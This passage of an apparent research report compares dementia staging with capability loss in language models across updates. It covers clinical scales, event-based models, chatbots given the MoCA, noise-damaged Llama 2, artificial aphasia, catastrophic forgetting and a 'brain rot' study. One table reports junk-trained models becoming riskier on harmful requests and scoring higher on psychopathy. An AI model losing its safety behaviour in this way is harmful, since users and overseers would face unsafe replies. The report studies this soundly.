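| Stage 4 and above | 238 | −8.75 | −1.93 |

One unit is the standard deviation among the people with normal amyloid. Nearly all of them manage their paperwork and appointments, so their scores vary little and one unit represents a small difference in ability. People with dementia could therefore start almost nine units down, and it would be wrong to multiply 1.93 by 15 and report a yearly loss of 29 IQ points.

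The declines in the first two groups could be due to chance. People in stage 2 declined faster than the comparison group overall, but not clearly faster among those from community studies rather than memory clinics. The ability to do harder activities seems to decline first. People in stage 1 were already getting worse at managing paperwork faster than people with normal amyloid, but the difference in making hot drinks appeared only in stage 2.

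Dubbelman and colleagues recorded each person's stage only at the start, so they compared people in different stages rather than following anyone from one stage to the next. At 0.32 units a year, a person would need about ten years to fall from the average level of stage 2 to that of stage 3. Either decline speeds up during stage 2, or many people in it are not progressing toward stage 3. The clinicians who judged severity may also have seen some of the questionnaire answers, which would make the stages match everyday decline more closely than they should.

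### Working out the order from data

Clinicians wrote these scales from experience. Since 2011 researchers have also used a statistical method, the event-based model, to infer the order of decline from test results. The method needs only one set of results per person. *A data-driven model of brain volume changes in progressive supranuclear palsy*, a study of a rarer brain disease, explains the reasoning with two measurements. If many patients have poor memory and normal vision, but hardly any have poor vision and normal memory, memory probably fails first.

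An event is the change of one measurement from normal to abnormal. With M measurements in a proposed order S, a person at stage m has had the first m events and none of the later ones. Firth, Primativo and colleagues (2020), in *Sequences of cognitive decline in typical Alzheimer's disease and posterior cortical atrophy*, give the likelihood of all the results X under that order:

P(X | S) = ∏ⱼ Σₘ [ ∏ᵢ₌₁…ₘ P(xᵢⱼ | Eᵢ) × ∏ᵢ₌ₘ₊₁…M P(xᵢⱼ | not Eᵢ) ]

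Here xᵢⱼ is person j's result on the measurement in position i of the order, and Eᵢ means that this measurement has become abnormal. Nobody knows a person's stage in advance, so the formula adds up the probabilities of that person's results at each stage from 0 to M, treating the stages as equally likely. It then multiplies the totals for all the people to get the likelihood of the order. The best order is the one with the highest likelihood.

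Suppose a patient has a poor memory score and a good vision score. The memory score has a probability of 0.8 if memory has become abnormal and 0.1 if it has not. The vision score has a probability of 0.2 if vision has become abnormal and 0.7 if it has not. The two possible orders then give:

memory first: (0.1 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.8 × 0.2) = 0.79

vision first: (0.7 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.1) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.25

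The three terms in each line are for stages 0, 1 and 2. This patient's results favour the memory-first order by about three to one, and ten patients with the same results would favour it by about 100,000 to one. The largest term in the first line, 0.56, is for stage 1, so the patient is most likely at stage 1.

To get the probabilities, researchers fit two overlapping curves to the scores on each test, one for normal results and one for abnormal results, so they don't have to choose a cut-off. The model produces the most likely order, an estimate of how certain each position is, and a stage for each person. With 17 measurements there are about 356 trillion possible orders, so a computer searches for the best one without trying them all.

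Firth and colleagues used 17 scores to estimate the order in which abilities fail in 61 people with typical Alzheimer's and 94 with posterior cortical atrophy, a condition, usually caused by Alzheimer's, in which vision fails early. In typical Alzheimer's, memory was among the first abilities to fail and vision was the last. In posterior cortical atrophy, the order was largely reversed, although arithmetic failed early in both.

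When the researchers retested patients, the stage had stayed the same or risen, within the model's margin of uncertainty, in 34 of 39 pairs of visits for typical Alzheimer's and 244 of 262 for posterior cortical atrophy. This is weaker support than the counts suggest, because most patients were already in very late stages at the start, and a patient who stays in the last stage counts as a success.

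The model placed four people with typical Alzheimer's at a very early stage because they did well at arithmetic and repeating digits, the first abilities in its order, even though some measurements later in the order were mildly abnormal. The formula also treats the tests as independent once the stage is known, but they are not. For example, someone who cannot see pictures properly will do badly on a test of memory for pictures.

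### Different orders for different patients

A single order of biomarker changes can mislead if the people in a study have different diseases or different forms of one disease. *A data-driven model of biomarker changes in sporadic Alzheimer's disease* (Young, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2014) applied the event-based model to 285 people, some healthy and some with memory problems. In the most likely order for the whole group, tau became abnormal before amyloid, the opposite of the usual view, but there was a lot of uncertainty about that order. Among people with abnormal amyloid, amyloid came first. Choosing people by their amyloid makes that result likely, but the same order appeared among carriers of APOE4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.

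Later methods allow several orders at once. In Subtype and Stage Inference, a computer looks for groups of patients who share an order, and estimates both the groups and their orders from the same data. If subtype c has order S_c and accounts for a fraction f_c of the patients, the likelihood of one person's results x becomes:

P(x) = Σ f_c × P(x | S_c)

The method then assigns each person a probability for each combination of subtype and stage. It can also divide the loss in each brain region into mild, moderate and severe steps, whereas the event-based model has only a single step from normal to abnormal.

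In *Uncovering the heterogeneity and temporal complexity of neurodegenerative diseases*, Young, Marinescu and colleagues (2018) used brain scans of 793 people to identify three subtypes of Alzheimer's. In the typical subtype, shrinkage began in the hippocampus and amygdala, which are important for memory and emotion. In the other two, it began in different parts of the cortex or in structures deep in the brain. The same three subtypes appeared in a second set of scans, almost all from other people.

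Subtype and stage together predicted who would go from mild cognitive impairment to Alzheimer's dementia better than either did alone. The risk was 1.57 times as high in the cortical subtype as in the deep-brain one, and 1.57 times as high in the typical subtype as in the cortical one. Each further stage raised the risk by 13%. But the method clearly assigned only 37% of people with mild cognitive impairment to a subtype, compared with 78% of those already diagnosed with Alzheimer's. The order a patient will follow is therefore least certain when a forecast would be most useful.

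### What a staging scale needs

A staging scale works only if people lose abilities in the same order and mostly do not regain them. Each stage must also mean the same thing for different people and predict what help they need.

Most patients with Alzheimer's lose abilities in a similar enough order for the CDR to put memory first, but some groups do not. Of the 118 people in Llibre-Guerra and colleagues' study who had early-onset disease without an inherited mutation, 57% first had trouble mainly with language, vision, behaviour or planning. Among those with a mutation, the figure was 8.5%. The 57% may be high because a specialist centre can attract unusual cases. Also, only about 5% of people with Alzheimer's become ill before 65. The order in which a language model loses abilities may depend on what each update teaches it, in which case two models could lose the same abilities in opposite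 orders.

The event-based model assumes that measurements only ever become more abnormal and that the process is irreversible, as *Comparison and aggregation of event sequences across ten cohorts* states. When a measurement can go either way, researchers may have to leave it out, as *Mapping Individualized Dual-Axis Network Topology in Focal Epilepsy* did with a measure of how connections in the brain reorganise. Dementia fits the assumption fairly well, but an AI model may not, because the next update may restore what the last one damaged, and a developer can return to an old checkpoint at once.

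Clinicians make stages comparable by measuring each patient against their own past and by using the same interview everywhere. *Mini Mental State Examination and Logical Memory scores* cites a study of older people in the community in which agreement on overall CDR grades was 0.95 between raters and 0.80 between repeated ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. Comparing patients is easier because nearly all adults could once dress themselves and find their way home. Language models have no such common set of tasks, since one may only grade search results while another writes software.

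The condition about help matters most to families. A person at stage 5 of the 2024 criteria needs someone in the house in the mornings, which no one could tell from a score of 14 out of 30. But Dubbelman and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how far a person can decline on their questionnaires before losing independence. For a model, the equivalent of care is human checking, so a manager should be able to tell from a useful stage how much of the model's work someone has to check.

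### A draft scale for an updated model

A scale for models could copy the CDR's rule of counting only decline from an earlier level. Before the first update, evaluators would list the jobs the model does in practice and separate long, multi-step jobs from short, single-step ones. They would run each job 100 times on the baseline checkpoint and keep those it completed at least 90 times without correction. After each update, they would rerun the same jobs and apply the same threshold.

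| Stage | What the model still completes without correction | Help it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Every job the baseline completed | The usual spot checks |
| 1 | All short jobs and most long ones | Someone checks the long jobs that now fail |
| 2 | All short jobs, but few or no long ones | Someone plans the work and checks each step |
| 3 | Only some short jobs | Someone checks everything |
| 4 | None of the jobs | The developer withdraws it or restores an old checkpoint |

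Long jobs will probably fail first because they have more steps that can go wrong. If a model gets each step right 99.8% of the time, and one mistake spoils the whole job, it completes a 50-step job 90% of the time (0.998⁵⁰). If an update lowers its accuracy to 99% per step, it completes the same job only 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰), while its results on short jobs barely change. Similarly, patients have trouble with paperwork before they have trouble making tea. The calculation assumes that accuracy falls equally at every step and that the model never catches its own mistakes.

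An insurance company has a model that has been through six updates. The numbers are invented, and show how many of 100 attempts succeeded without correction:

| Job | Length | Baseline | After six updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handle a claim from first letter to decision | Long | 91 | 97 |
| Write and test a small program | Long | 90 | 99 |
| Compile the monthly report | Long | 92 | 96 |
| Summarise a letter | Short | 97 | 98 |
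| Find the dates and amounts in a letter | Short | 98 | 99 |
| Translate a letter from Portuguese | Short | 96 | 41 |
| Check a contract against company policy | Long | 35 | 93 |

The average has risen from 85.6 to 89.0, so an evaluator who looked only at the average would report an improvement. Checking contracts does not count towards the stage because the baseline could not do it reliably. The model has lost one of the six jobs that do count.

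No stage fits this model. It no longer translates reliably, which rules out stage 0, and also stages 1 and 2, since both require it to do all the short jobs. Stage 3 is the nearest match for the short jobs, but it would have staff checking every claim, even though the model handles claims better than before. A majority rule would give stage 0, since five of the six jobs are intact, and the record would not show the loss. The CDR likewise gives a 0 to a patient with normal memory and one badly damaged area. Such patients are unusual, but models may commonly lose one ability while improving overall.

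The result for claims could also mislead. If only two of the 100 test claims included a letter in Portuguese, the model could fail both and still score 97. An office in Leeds would find the new version better at everything it does, while an office in Lisbon would have to correct most of its claims. A single stage for both offices cannot predict what help either one needs. A score of 41 also doesn't prove that the model has lost the ability to translate, because it might translate correctly again with a different prompt.

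The company could rate each function separately and record a severe loss in translation from Portuguese and no loss elsewhere. Staff would then know to check only the Portuguese letters. But this is a profile of the AI model's abilities, closer to the CDR's six separate ratings than to its overall grade, and a manager following 40 functions would have to read 40 ratings. If a seventh update raised translation to 94, that rating would go from severe loss to none in one step, a recovery that is not possible in the event-based model.

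## Dementia tests and artificial damage tried on language models

Some researchers have given chatbots the screening tests that doctors use for dementia. Others have deliberately damaged a model's weights, a little at a time, to see which abilities failed first. Only the second kind of study made a model get worse, though the screening tests got more press coverage.

### Five chatbots take the MoCA

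Dayan, Uliel and Koplewitz (2024) gave the MoCA to five chatbots for *Age against the machine*, a paper in the Christmas issue of the British medical journal BMJ. They typed the instructions a patient would hear and marked the answers by the official rules, which count 26 or more out of 30 as normal. They adapted some tasks. Patients tap the table whenever they hear the letter A, for example, while the chatbots read the letters and marked each A with an asterisk or the word "tap". For the drawing tasks, the chatbots could use typed characters.

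| Task (maximum points) | ChatGPT 4 | ChatGPT 4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.0 | Gemini 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying a cube (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Drawing a clock (3) | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tapping at the letter A (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Counting down in sevens (3) | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Listing words (1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Recalling five words later (5) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
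| Knowing the date and place (6) | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Tasks on which all five scored the same (10) | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| **Total (30)** | **25** | **26** | **25** | **16** | **22** |

Dayan and colleagues concluded that every chatbot except ChatGPT 4o showed signs of mild cognitive impairment, and that "older" chatbots, meaning those released earlier, tend to do worse, as older patients do. They added that the six-point difference between the two Gemini versions, released less than a year apart, might indicate rapidly progressing dementia.

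ChatGPT 4o scored one point higher than ChatGPT 4 because it drew a cube, which it managed only after the researchers told it to use typed characters. Each chatbot has only one total score, so we can't tell whether the one-point difference is due to chance.

Four of the chatbots gave the correct date but lost two points because they did not name the place and city they were in. With those two points, ChatGPT 4 and Claude would each have scored 27, which is normal. A patient who cannot name the city may be seriously ill, but a chatbot cannot identify the location of its servers unless it has been given that information. The date is not stored in a model's weights either, so the surrounding software must have supplied it. These questions therefore partly test what information the company's software supplies to the model.

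The recall task also means something different for a language model. A patient has to hold five words in memory for several minutes while doing something else. In a chatbot conversation, the software normally sends the model everything written so far at each turn, so the words are still in its input. Both Gemini versions failed anyway, although Gemini 1.5 produced four or all five words after a hint (the paper reports both numbers). The failure is real but hard to see as forgetting. *Redundancy-as-masking* stretches the clinical language further by proposing an "Artificial Age Score" that treats poor recall after a session reset as memory ageing, even though a reset changes none of the model's weights.

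### A joke, and the objection to it

Dayan and colleagues published their playful paper in the BMJ's Christmas issue, which traditionally carries light-hearted research. They compared the chatbots' lack of concern for a boy about to fall in a standard test picture to the loss of empathy in frontotemporal dementia. They wrote that they used all such terms only as a metaphor and did not mean that programs can have neurodegenerative diseases.

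Much of the joke did not reach the public. BMJ Group, the publisher, presented the findings seriously in its press release, *Almost all leading AI chatbots show signs of cognitive decline*, though it did mention the Christmas issue and the differences between brains and models. According to *Age against the machine*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, quite a few news outlets then ran the story without irony.

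The main objection in the comments under that post came from a reader called Haamu, who distinguished impairment, which is a status, from decline, which is a process. ChatGPT 4 scored below its successor because it was weaker from the start, and nothing in the study suggests that it had got worse since its release. Haamu also thought a single trained model was unlikely to decline at all. Another reader, Michael Vnuk, pointed out that a model which keeps receiving new training material could change with age, and might get worse if the material were bad.

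Both are right. Testing five products at about the same time gives a starting point for each but no rate of decline. The later Gemini version scored six points higher than the earlier one, so treating their scores as before and after would show a gain. Finding a decline would have required repeated tests of one model.

Results from newer models don't support a link with age either. *The AI Imitation Game* (Wen, 2025), a master's thesis, used a different dementia screening test, scored out of 22. ChatGPT-4o scored 20 to 21, but versions of the newer GPT-5 scored only 15 to 17. By the BMJ paper's reasoning, GPT-5 would be the model with dementia. Wen also found that scores rose moderately when the models were instructed to think step by step, so some of the missing points reflect how the models approached the test rather than what they could do.

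*Screening cognitive assessments (MMSE, CDT, MoCA) of eight large language models* covers GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 and five others, each tested three times. Claude did best but did not get full marks on either the MMSE or the MoCA. The models did well on language and very unevenly on pictures. The hardest tasks were clock drawing and trail-making, which involves joining numbers and letters in alternating order. All five chatbots in the BMJ study had also failed the trail-making task. A weakness found in nearly every model, old or new, probably comes from how developers build language models or how testers present the pictures, so it is not a sign that any of the models has lost an ability.

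Repeating the test on one product is hard because companies keep revising their models. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools*, which used Italian tests of planning and self-control, concludes that only a "frozen" model would allow anyone to replicate the results. In *COGNILENS*, a thesis proposal, Guerne (2026) plans to alter one model gradually, save checkpoints along the way, give each an adapted MoCA, and compare the scores with the model's starting level, which the BMJ study did not do. A model that fails most of the tasks at the start would be unsuitable, since its scores could not fall much further. Guerne's purpose is to detect Alzheimer's in people, and the proposal has no results yet.

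### Adding noise until the IQ falls

Alexos, Tsai and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Erosion*, did follow one model through a decline, which they caused themselves. They took the largest version of Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, and added random noise to the weights:

new weight = old weight + ε, where ε is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ

The noise scale is the standard deviation σ, and a larger σ means more damage. At each noise level, the model took an IQ test of 50 verbal and 26 numerical questions from Mensa material. Its IQ was about 114 without noise, wavered at low noise, and fell steeply once σ passed about 0.002. At still higher levels, the model repeated itself, wrote gibberish or did not reply.

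Alexos and colleagues compare this curve with Alzheimer's disease, in which a long slow decline gives way to a steep one. But the patients' curve is plotted against time and the model's against noise, and there is no natural rate for converting noise into years. If the noise scale grew by 0.0002 a year, the model would take ten years to reach 0.002 and another five to reach 0.003. If the noise doubled every year, getting from 0.002 to 0.003 would take seven months. The same IQ scores could therefore look like a gentle decline or a sudden collapse, depending on how fast the noise is assumed to grow.

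The researchers also chose their method because it produced a smooth decline. In earlier trials on a small program that judged whether tweets were positive or negative, they tried deleting connections and switching off units, but settled on noise because deletion did not produce "the preferred outcome". With Llama 2, adding noise throughout the network made the model fail almost at once, so they added it only to the first half of its blocks. The smooth decline therefore depended on how they damaged the model, and other damage to a language model need not produce one.

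The paper's most interesting claim is that a damaged model loses abilities in a particular order. If models always lost arithmetic before language, evaluators could use that sequence to define stages of decline. However, the abstract gives two different orders. In the first, the model loses mathematics, then language, along with its understanding of the questions. In the second, it loses abstract thinking, then mathematics, then language.

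The paper prints a few of the questions and answers, enough for a rough check. The model had to fill a gap in a number series, such as 53, 47, …, 35, or complete a word analogy, such as "mother is to girl as father is to boy". Alexos and colleagues mark the answers to the number questions, and the intended answers to the analogies are clear enough for a reader to mark those too.

| Noise scale | Five number series | Word questions |
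|---|---|---|
| None | 2 right | 2 of 5 analogies right |
| 0.0016 | 1 right | 1 of 5 analogies right |
| 0.0027 | Answers only "22" | Misunderstands a different word puzzle completely |
| 0.0030 | Not shown | Repeats the answer choices for every analogy |

In these examples, the two abilities decline together. Ten questions can't rule out an order that might appear across all 76, but the IQ score can't confirm one because it combines both kinds of question. The claimed order also doesn't match the clinical studies that Alexos and colleagues cite, although they describe their findings as in accordance with human studies. In the clinical studies, trouble finding words comes first, often before any diagnosis, whereas the model is supposed to lose language last.

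### Reserve in brains and networks

Some people with the brain changes of Alzheimer's never develop symptoms, possibly because they have more reserve, meaning their brains can take more damage before performance falls. Researchers distinguish brain reserve, which comes from having more neurons, from cognitive reserve, which comes from using them more efficiently. Someone with a lot of reserve can keep scoring normally on cognitive tests while the disease spreads, so a normal score is a poor measure of damage.

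Language models have something similar. In *Too Big to Fail*, Li, Sheng and colleagues (2024) disabled attention heads, the parts of a network that bring in information from earlier words. They used GPT-2, an early OpenAI model released in several sizes, and measured the harm by perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 5 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens each time.

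Li and colleagues found that doing similar harm to larger models required disabling a larger share of their attention heads. For example, if disabling 14 of the 144 heads in the smallest GPT-2, about 10%, did a certain amount of harm, then doing the same harm to the large version, which has 720 heads, would require disabling more than 72.

The study grew out of work on patients. *GPT-D*, by Li, Knopman and colleagues, had paired GPT-2 with a deliberately degraded copy of itself to tell the speech of people with Alzheimer's from that of healthy people. According to Guerne, the method was right 85% of the time. Nearly all research on dementia and language models uses the models to learn about the disease, but little of it uses damaged models. Peled-Cohen and Reichart (2025) reviewed more than 240 papers on language technology and dementia and listed artificially degraded models among the directions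 still unexplored.

Part of a network's reserve comes from components that can cover for each other. *Copy Suppression* (2023) describes two heads in the small GPT-2 that both make the model less likely to repeat a word it has already seen. When researchers remove the earlier head, the word is still a strong candidate when it reaches the later one, which then suppresses it more strongly than usual, so the output changes less than the damage would suggest. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), researchers removed five heads that help a model continue a repeated passage, and the medium and large versions of GPT-2 compensated the most.

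Training can give a model more reserve against damage without making it larger. *Multitasking Models are Robust to Structural Failure* (2022) compared GPT-2 models trained on one language and on two, after deleting up to 40% of their attention weights at random or adding noise. The bilingual model became more robust, but only after eight passes through the training data. The comparison was inspired by a theory that speaking two languages protects people against dementia.

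Reserve also depends on where the damage occurs. When *Plausibility Processing in Transformer Language Models* (2023) removed single heads from GPT-2, most removals hardly changed its perplexity of 5.47, but removing one head in the first layer raised it to 7.27. An evaluator who knew only that a model had lost one head could not tell whether the loss was serious.

Because of reserve, flat test scores are weak evidence that an update did no damage. A large model might absorb several harmful updates without visible change, then fail after one more that was no worse than the others. Li and colleagues did not test this, since they disabled heads and never retrained the model, but it would follow from reserve if damage from updates added up the way damage from disabled heads does.

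### Artificial aphasia

The most careful comparison between damaged models and patients concerns aphasia, a loss of language that usually follows a stroke. Doctors have a detailed vocabulary for how language fails, and researchers can apply it to a model's writing. However, aphasia is not dementia, and the damage from a stroke happens all at once.

Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, damaged five small open models from the Llama, Gemma and OLMo families, each with about a billion weights. Each layer has two main parts. The attention part determines how much each earlier word matters, using four blocks of weights called query, key, value and output. The feed-forward part then processes each word's information separately, using three blocks called gate, up and down. For each lesion, the researchers set 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights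 in one block of one layer to zero. They did this layer by layer in all five models, making 2,528 lesions.

Each damaged model answered 20 prompts from the Text Aphasia Battery, a set of written language tasks such as describing a scene, understanding a sentence or repeating a phrase. Another AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, marked each of 21 symptoms as present or absent in every answer. It did the same for 6,000 texts from people, with 1,000 from people with each of five types of aphasia and 1,000 from people without aphasia.

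All the symptoms appeared in the damaged models, but in very different proportions.

| Symptom | Human texts | Damaged models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Stuck in a repeating loop | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

When asked to describe a scene, a typical damaged model wrote repeatedly that the boy was pushing the girl. The damaged models rarely had trouble finding words, one of the most common complaints of people with aphasia and an early one in Alzheimer's.

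The models' symptoms did not form the clinical types either. Doctors recognise a type such as Broca's aphasia, in which speech is halting and has little grammar, by certain symptoms that occur together. In a smaller set of texts that human speech specialists had marked, 50 of the 306 human samples fitted a classical type, but none of the 255 model samples did. Among the people, 33 pairs of symptoms tended to occur together, compared with three among the models.

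Earlier studies had reported that damaged models reproduce human types of aphasia. Roll and colleagues partly confirmed this, since some lesions gave results closer to one type than to another. But someone who looked only for the closest human type would always find one, even if the resemblance was weak, and would miss that the damaged model almost never had trouble finding a word.

The symptoms still varied with the location of the damage. Lesions in the feed-forward part led more often to vague, formulaic or wandering text, while lesions in the attention part did relatively more harm to fluency and word forms. The differences were small, with at least one symptom in 59.4% of answers after feed-forward damage and 56.8% after attention damage. Grammar suffered most from damage to the earliest layers, and damage beyond about 70% of the way through the model had almost no effect.

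Reserve appeared again in the experiments by Roll and colleagues. In a model with seven billion weights, wiping out a block in a single layer produced no detectable symptoms. Symptoms appeared only when they damaged several layers at once. Among the small models, those trained to follow instructions showed 81% fewer symptoms than those without that training.

Some of the gap between people and models comes from the method. The models always chose the most probable next token, which encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues let them pick less probable tokens too in a follow-up, the results for repetition changed. Details of the results for individual symptoms also depended on which AI model did the scoring. Neither problem easily explains why a symptom found in more than a fifth of the human texts appeared in one in 300 model answers.

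The match is closer when researchers compare how difficult each item is. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) added noise to LLaVA, a 13-billion-weight model that can describe pictures, and had it name 175 pictures that 88 people with aphasia had also named. They sorted the responses into eight categories, including correct answers, and checked whether the model and the patients gave each kind of response to the same pictures.

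The model's errors correlated with human errors in six categories, including mistakes of meaning such as calling a cat a dog, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.50. The two exceptions were real words that sound like the right one, such as "mat" for "cat", and invented words unrelated to it. Yang and colleagues had predicted these exceptions because LLaVA works with written fragments and has no stage at which it assembles sounds. The match in the other categories is moderate, and may partly arise because uncommon objects are hard for anyone to name. Still, knowing how the model is built proved a better guide to its errors than the names of human syndromes.

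### What random damage can teach about training

All these experiments either damaged weights without regard to what the weights do or removed parts that the researchers picked. An update changes weights in whatever direction improves the model's results on the new data. Artificial damage and updates can do very different harm even when they change the weights by the same total amount.

A simplified calculation shows why. If a model is already about as good at a skill as it can be, and the weights affect that skill independently, a small change raises the loss on the skill by roughly:

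rise in loss ≈ ½ × Σ hᵢ × dᵢ²

Here dᵢ is the change in weight i, and hᵢ measures how sensitive the skill is to that weight. Suppose a hypothetical model has 1,000 weights, of which only ten matter for translating Portuguese, all equally. Random noise spreads evenly, so about 1% of the total squared change lands on those ten. For the same total squared change, an update that changes only those ten weights does 100 times as much harm to translation as the noise, and an update that leaves them alone does none.

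Real updates probably fall somewhere in between. In Anand's editing experiment, random changes as large as the edits caused almost none of the same harm, so using noise to estimate the risk would have made the edits look safe.

Training also improves something, which random damage rarely does. Llama 2 with added noise got worse at numbers and words together, and eventually wrote gibberish that any user would notice. But a model that loses its Portuguese during an update may write better English than before, so the repetition and nonsense seen in damaged models would be poor warning signs of that kind of loss.

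Deliberate damage is more useful for checking the tests. An evaluator can copy a checkpoint, add noise in small steps, and find the least damage that a set of tests detects. Roll and colleagues removed a whole block of weights from a seven-billion-weight model without producing a symptom, and an evaluator needs to know whether such a loss can go unnoticed before relying on a clean result. A test that detects faint noise could still miss the loss of one language. To check, the evaluator would have to train a copy of the model until it could no longer use Portuguese, for example, and see whether the score changed.

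## How repeated training wears away a model's abilities

An update that teaches a model medicine can weaken its Portuguese, because the two abilities share weights. This is called catastrophic forgetting, although the losses are often small and confined to a few abilities. Whether a model can have a rate of decline depends on how these losses add up over many updates.

### Why learning one thing changes another

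An update consists of many small training steps, sometimes thousands. At each step, an algorithm takes a few of the new examples, works out how the loss on them would change if each weight moved, and shifts all the weights a little in the direction that lowers it:

new weights = old weights − learning rate × slope of the loss on the new examples

The learning rate sets how far the weights move. Old tasks don't appear in the formula for updating them, so nothing in it protects those tasks. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyzes a simplified model that mixes an old kind of answer with a new kind. It proves that if the training data contains only new answers, the loss is lowest when the share of old answers falls to zero, even though the model could produce both kinds well.

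The effect of an update on an old task is roughly:

change in old loss ≈ g · d + ½ × dᵀHd

Here d lists the changes to the weights, and g and H are the slope and curvature of the old task's loss. The first term measures how steeply that loss rises or falls as the weights start to move. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) points out that the way an algorithm builds a step does not determine this term's sign. When it is negative, learning a new task can briefly help an old one. The second term measures how quickly the slope changes as the weights move.

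After long training on the old task, a model is near the bottom of a valley in the loss, where the slope is close to zero, so most of the harm comes from the curvature. *Parameter Importance is Not Static* (2026) traces this use of the formula to a 2017 paper by Kirkpatrick and colleagues. The simpler sum used earlier for random damage is the special case in which the slope is zero and the weights affect the old task independently.

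Suppose a model has only two weights, and an update changes them by a and b. The old loss has a slope of 0.2 for the first weight and −0.1 for the second. Its curvature is 8 for the first, 1 for the second, and 2 for the two in combination. The formula becomes:

change in old loss ≈ 0.2a − 0.1b + ½ × (8a² + 4ab + b²)

If an update raises the first weight by 0.3 and the second by 0.1, the slope term is 0.05 and the curvature term is 0.425, so the old loss rises by 0.475. If it instead lowers the first weight by 0.1 and raises the second by 0.3, the terms are −0.05 and 0.025, so the old loss falls by 0.025. The effects differ this much even though both updates move the weights the same distance.

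The formula also shows that identical-looking updates can cause a steady or an accelerating decline, depending on whether they push the weights the same way. Suppose the harmful change arrives in ten equal updates, each moving the first weight by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. The first update raises the old loss by 0.009 and the tenth by 0.086, about nine times as much, because the loss rises more steeply further from its minimum. If each update instead moved the weights in an unrelated random direction, the average harm per update would stay the same.

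Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested the curvature term on small language models fine-tuned on computer code. It usually predicted more forgetting than they observed. The prediction was close at low fine-tuning learning rates but overestimated forgetting at high ones, so the formula works better as a rough upper limit than as a forecast.

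They also found that longer pre-training made the valley steeper in the directions that fine-tuning took, so a model with better scores could be more fragile. With a training method that favours flatter valleys, the loss on general text rose by 0.1 after fine-tuning on code, compared with 0.5 under the usual method. A flat valley is a form of reserve that test scores don't measure. In a larger experiment with a billion-weight model, the flatter version scored slightly lower before fine-tuning (42.9 against 43.2) but lost 31% less during training on mathematics. It had no advantage after training on music data.

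The slope term can be substantial. *Does Learning Order Explain Forgetting?* (2026) measured both terms in an image-recognition network. The slope accounted for 57% of the damage when forgetting was slow, but curvature accounted for 77% when forgetting was fast. Slope matters more in a long series of updates because the first update usually moves the model away from the bottom of the valley for its earlier tasks.

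### Features that merge

The formula estimates how much worse a model gets at an old task, but doesn't show what goes wrong inside the model. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (Chen, Zhu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation based on features, which are properties of a text that a model represents internally, such as formal wording or a mention of money.

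A model represents each point in a text as a long list of numbers, and each feature corresponds to a direction in the space of possible lists. There are far more features than numbers in the list, so the directions can't all be at right angles, and each feature slightly interferes with some of the others. During pre-training on varied text, few features are active at once, so the interference rarely matters, and the directions stay nearly at right angles.

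Fine-tuning on narrow data can make a model lose the distinction between two features. In a collection of legal contracts, for example, formal wording and legal obligation nearly always occur together. Keeping their directions separate takes up space and brings no benefit on this data, so training can merge them into one. Afterwards, a wedding invitation, which has formal wording but no legal obligation, produces a signal that is half one feature and half the other. The legal obligation half pushes the model towards words that belong in a contract.

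Whether the answer changes depends on its margin, which is the best next token's lead over the second-best. If the false signal cuts this lead by 0.4, a lead of 2.0 shrinks to 1.6 and the answer stays the same, but a lead of 0.3 disappears and the answer flips. This would explain why Sheng and Lu found that lost multiple-choice answers were concentrated where the old model had low confidence. It also explains how a small, smooth change in the weights can make a correct answer suddenly wrong.

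The theory relies on strong simplifications, such as treating each feature as having its own weights. A training method the researchers built on the theory preserved general abilities better than rival methods across 14 fine-tuning tasks. That result is encouraging, but the method could work even if the theory is wrong.

### "Brain rot" from social media posts

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, tested whether trivial text makes models worse. They took four open models with between half a billion and eight billion weights and continued their pre-training on Twitter posts. The junk posts were short and popular, with fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, replies and shares. The control posts had more than 100 tokens and no likes, replies or shares. Both conditions used the same amount of text, about 1.2 million tokens, and every model then had a short round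 of training in following instructions.

Across the four models, junk did more harm than the control posts to reasoning, the handling of long texts, and safety, though some of the differences were small by the usual statistical standards. The researchers also trained separate copies of one model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, on five mixtures:

| Test | Original model | 0% junk | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
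| Science questions, reasoning step by step | 77.2 | 72.1 | 71.2 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 57.2 |
| Finding information in long texts | 93.9 | 89.7 | 89.7 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 71.0 |
| Risk on harmful requests (higher is worse) | 61.4 | 68.0 | 68.6 | 89.0 | 90.6 | 88.8 |
| Psychopathy score (higher is worse) | 2.2 | 39.7 | 39.3 | 29.4 | 74.1 | 75.7 |

The reasoning score fell by 2.8 points over the first half of the range and by 12.1 over the second. Each score comes from a separate copy of the same starting model, and all five copies received the same amount of training but with different shares of junk. The scores therefore can't be read as stages of an illness, and the table can't show how one model would decline if it kept training on junk.

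The shape of the curve also depends on what counts as junk. Xing and colleagues tried a second definition, in which another AI model sorted the posts by quality. Under this definition, the reasoning score stayed between 76.6 and 77.6 up to a junk share of 80%, and dropped to 67.7 only at 100%.

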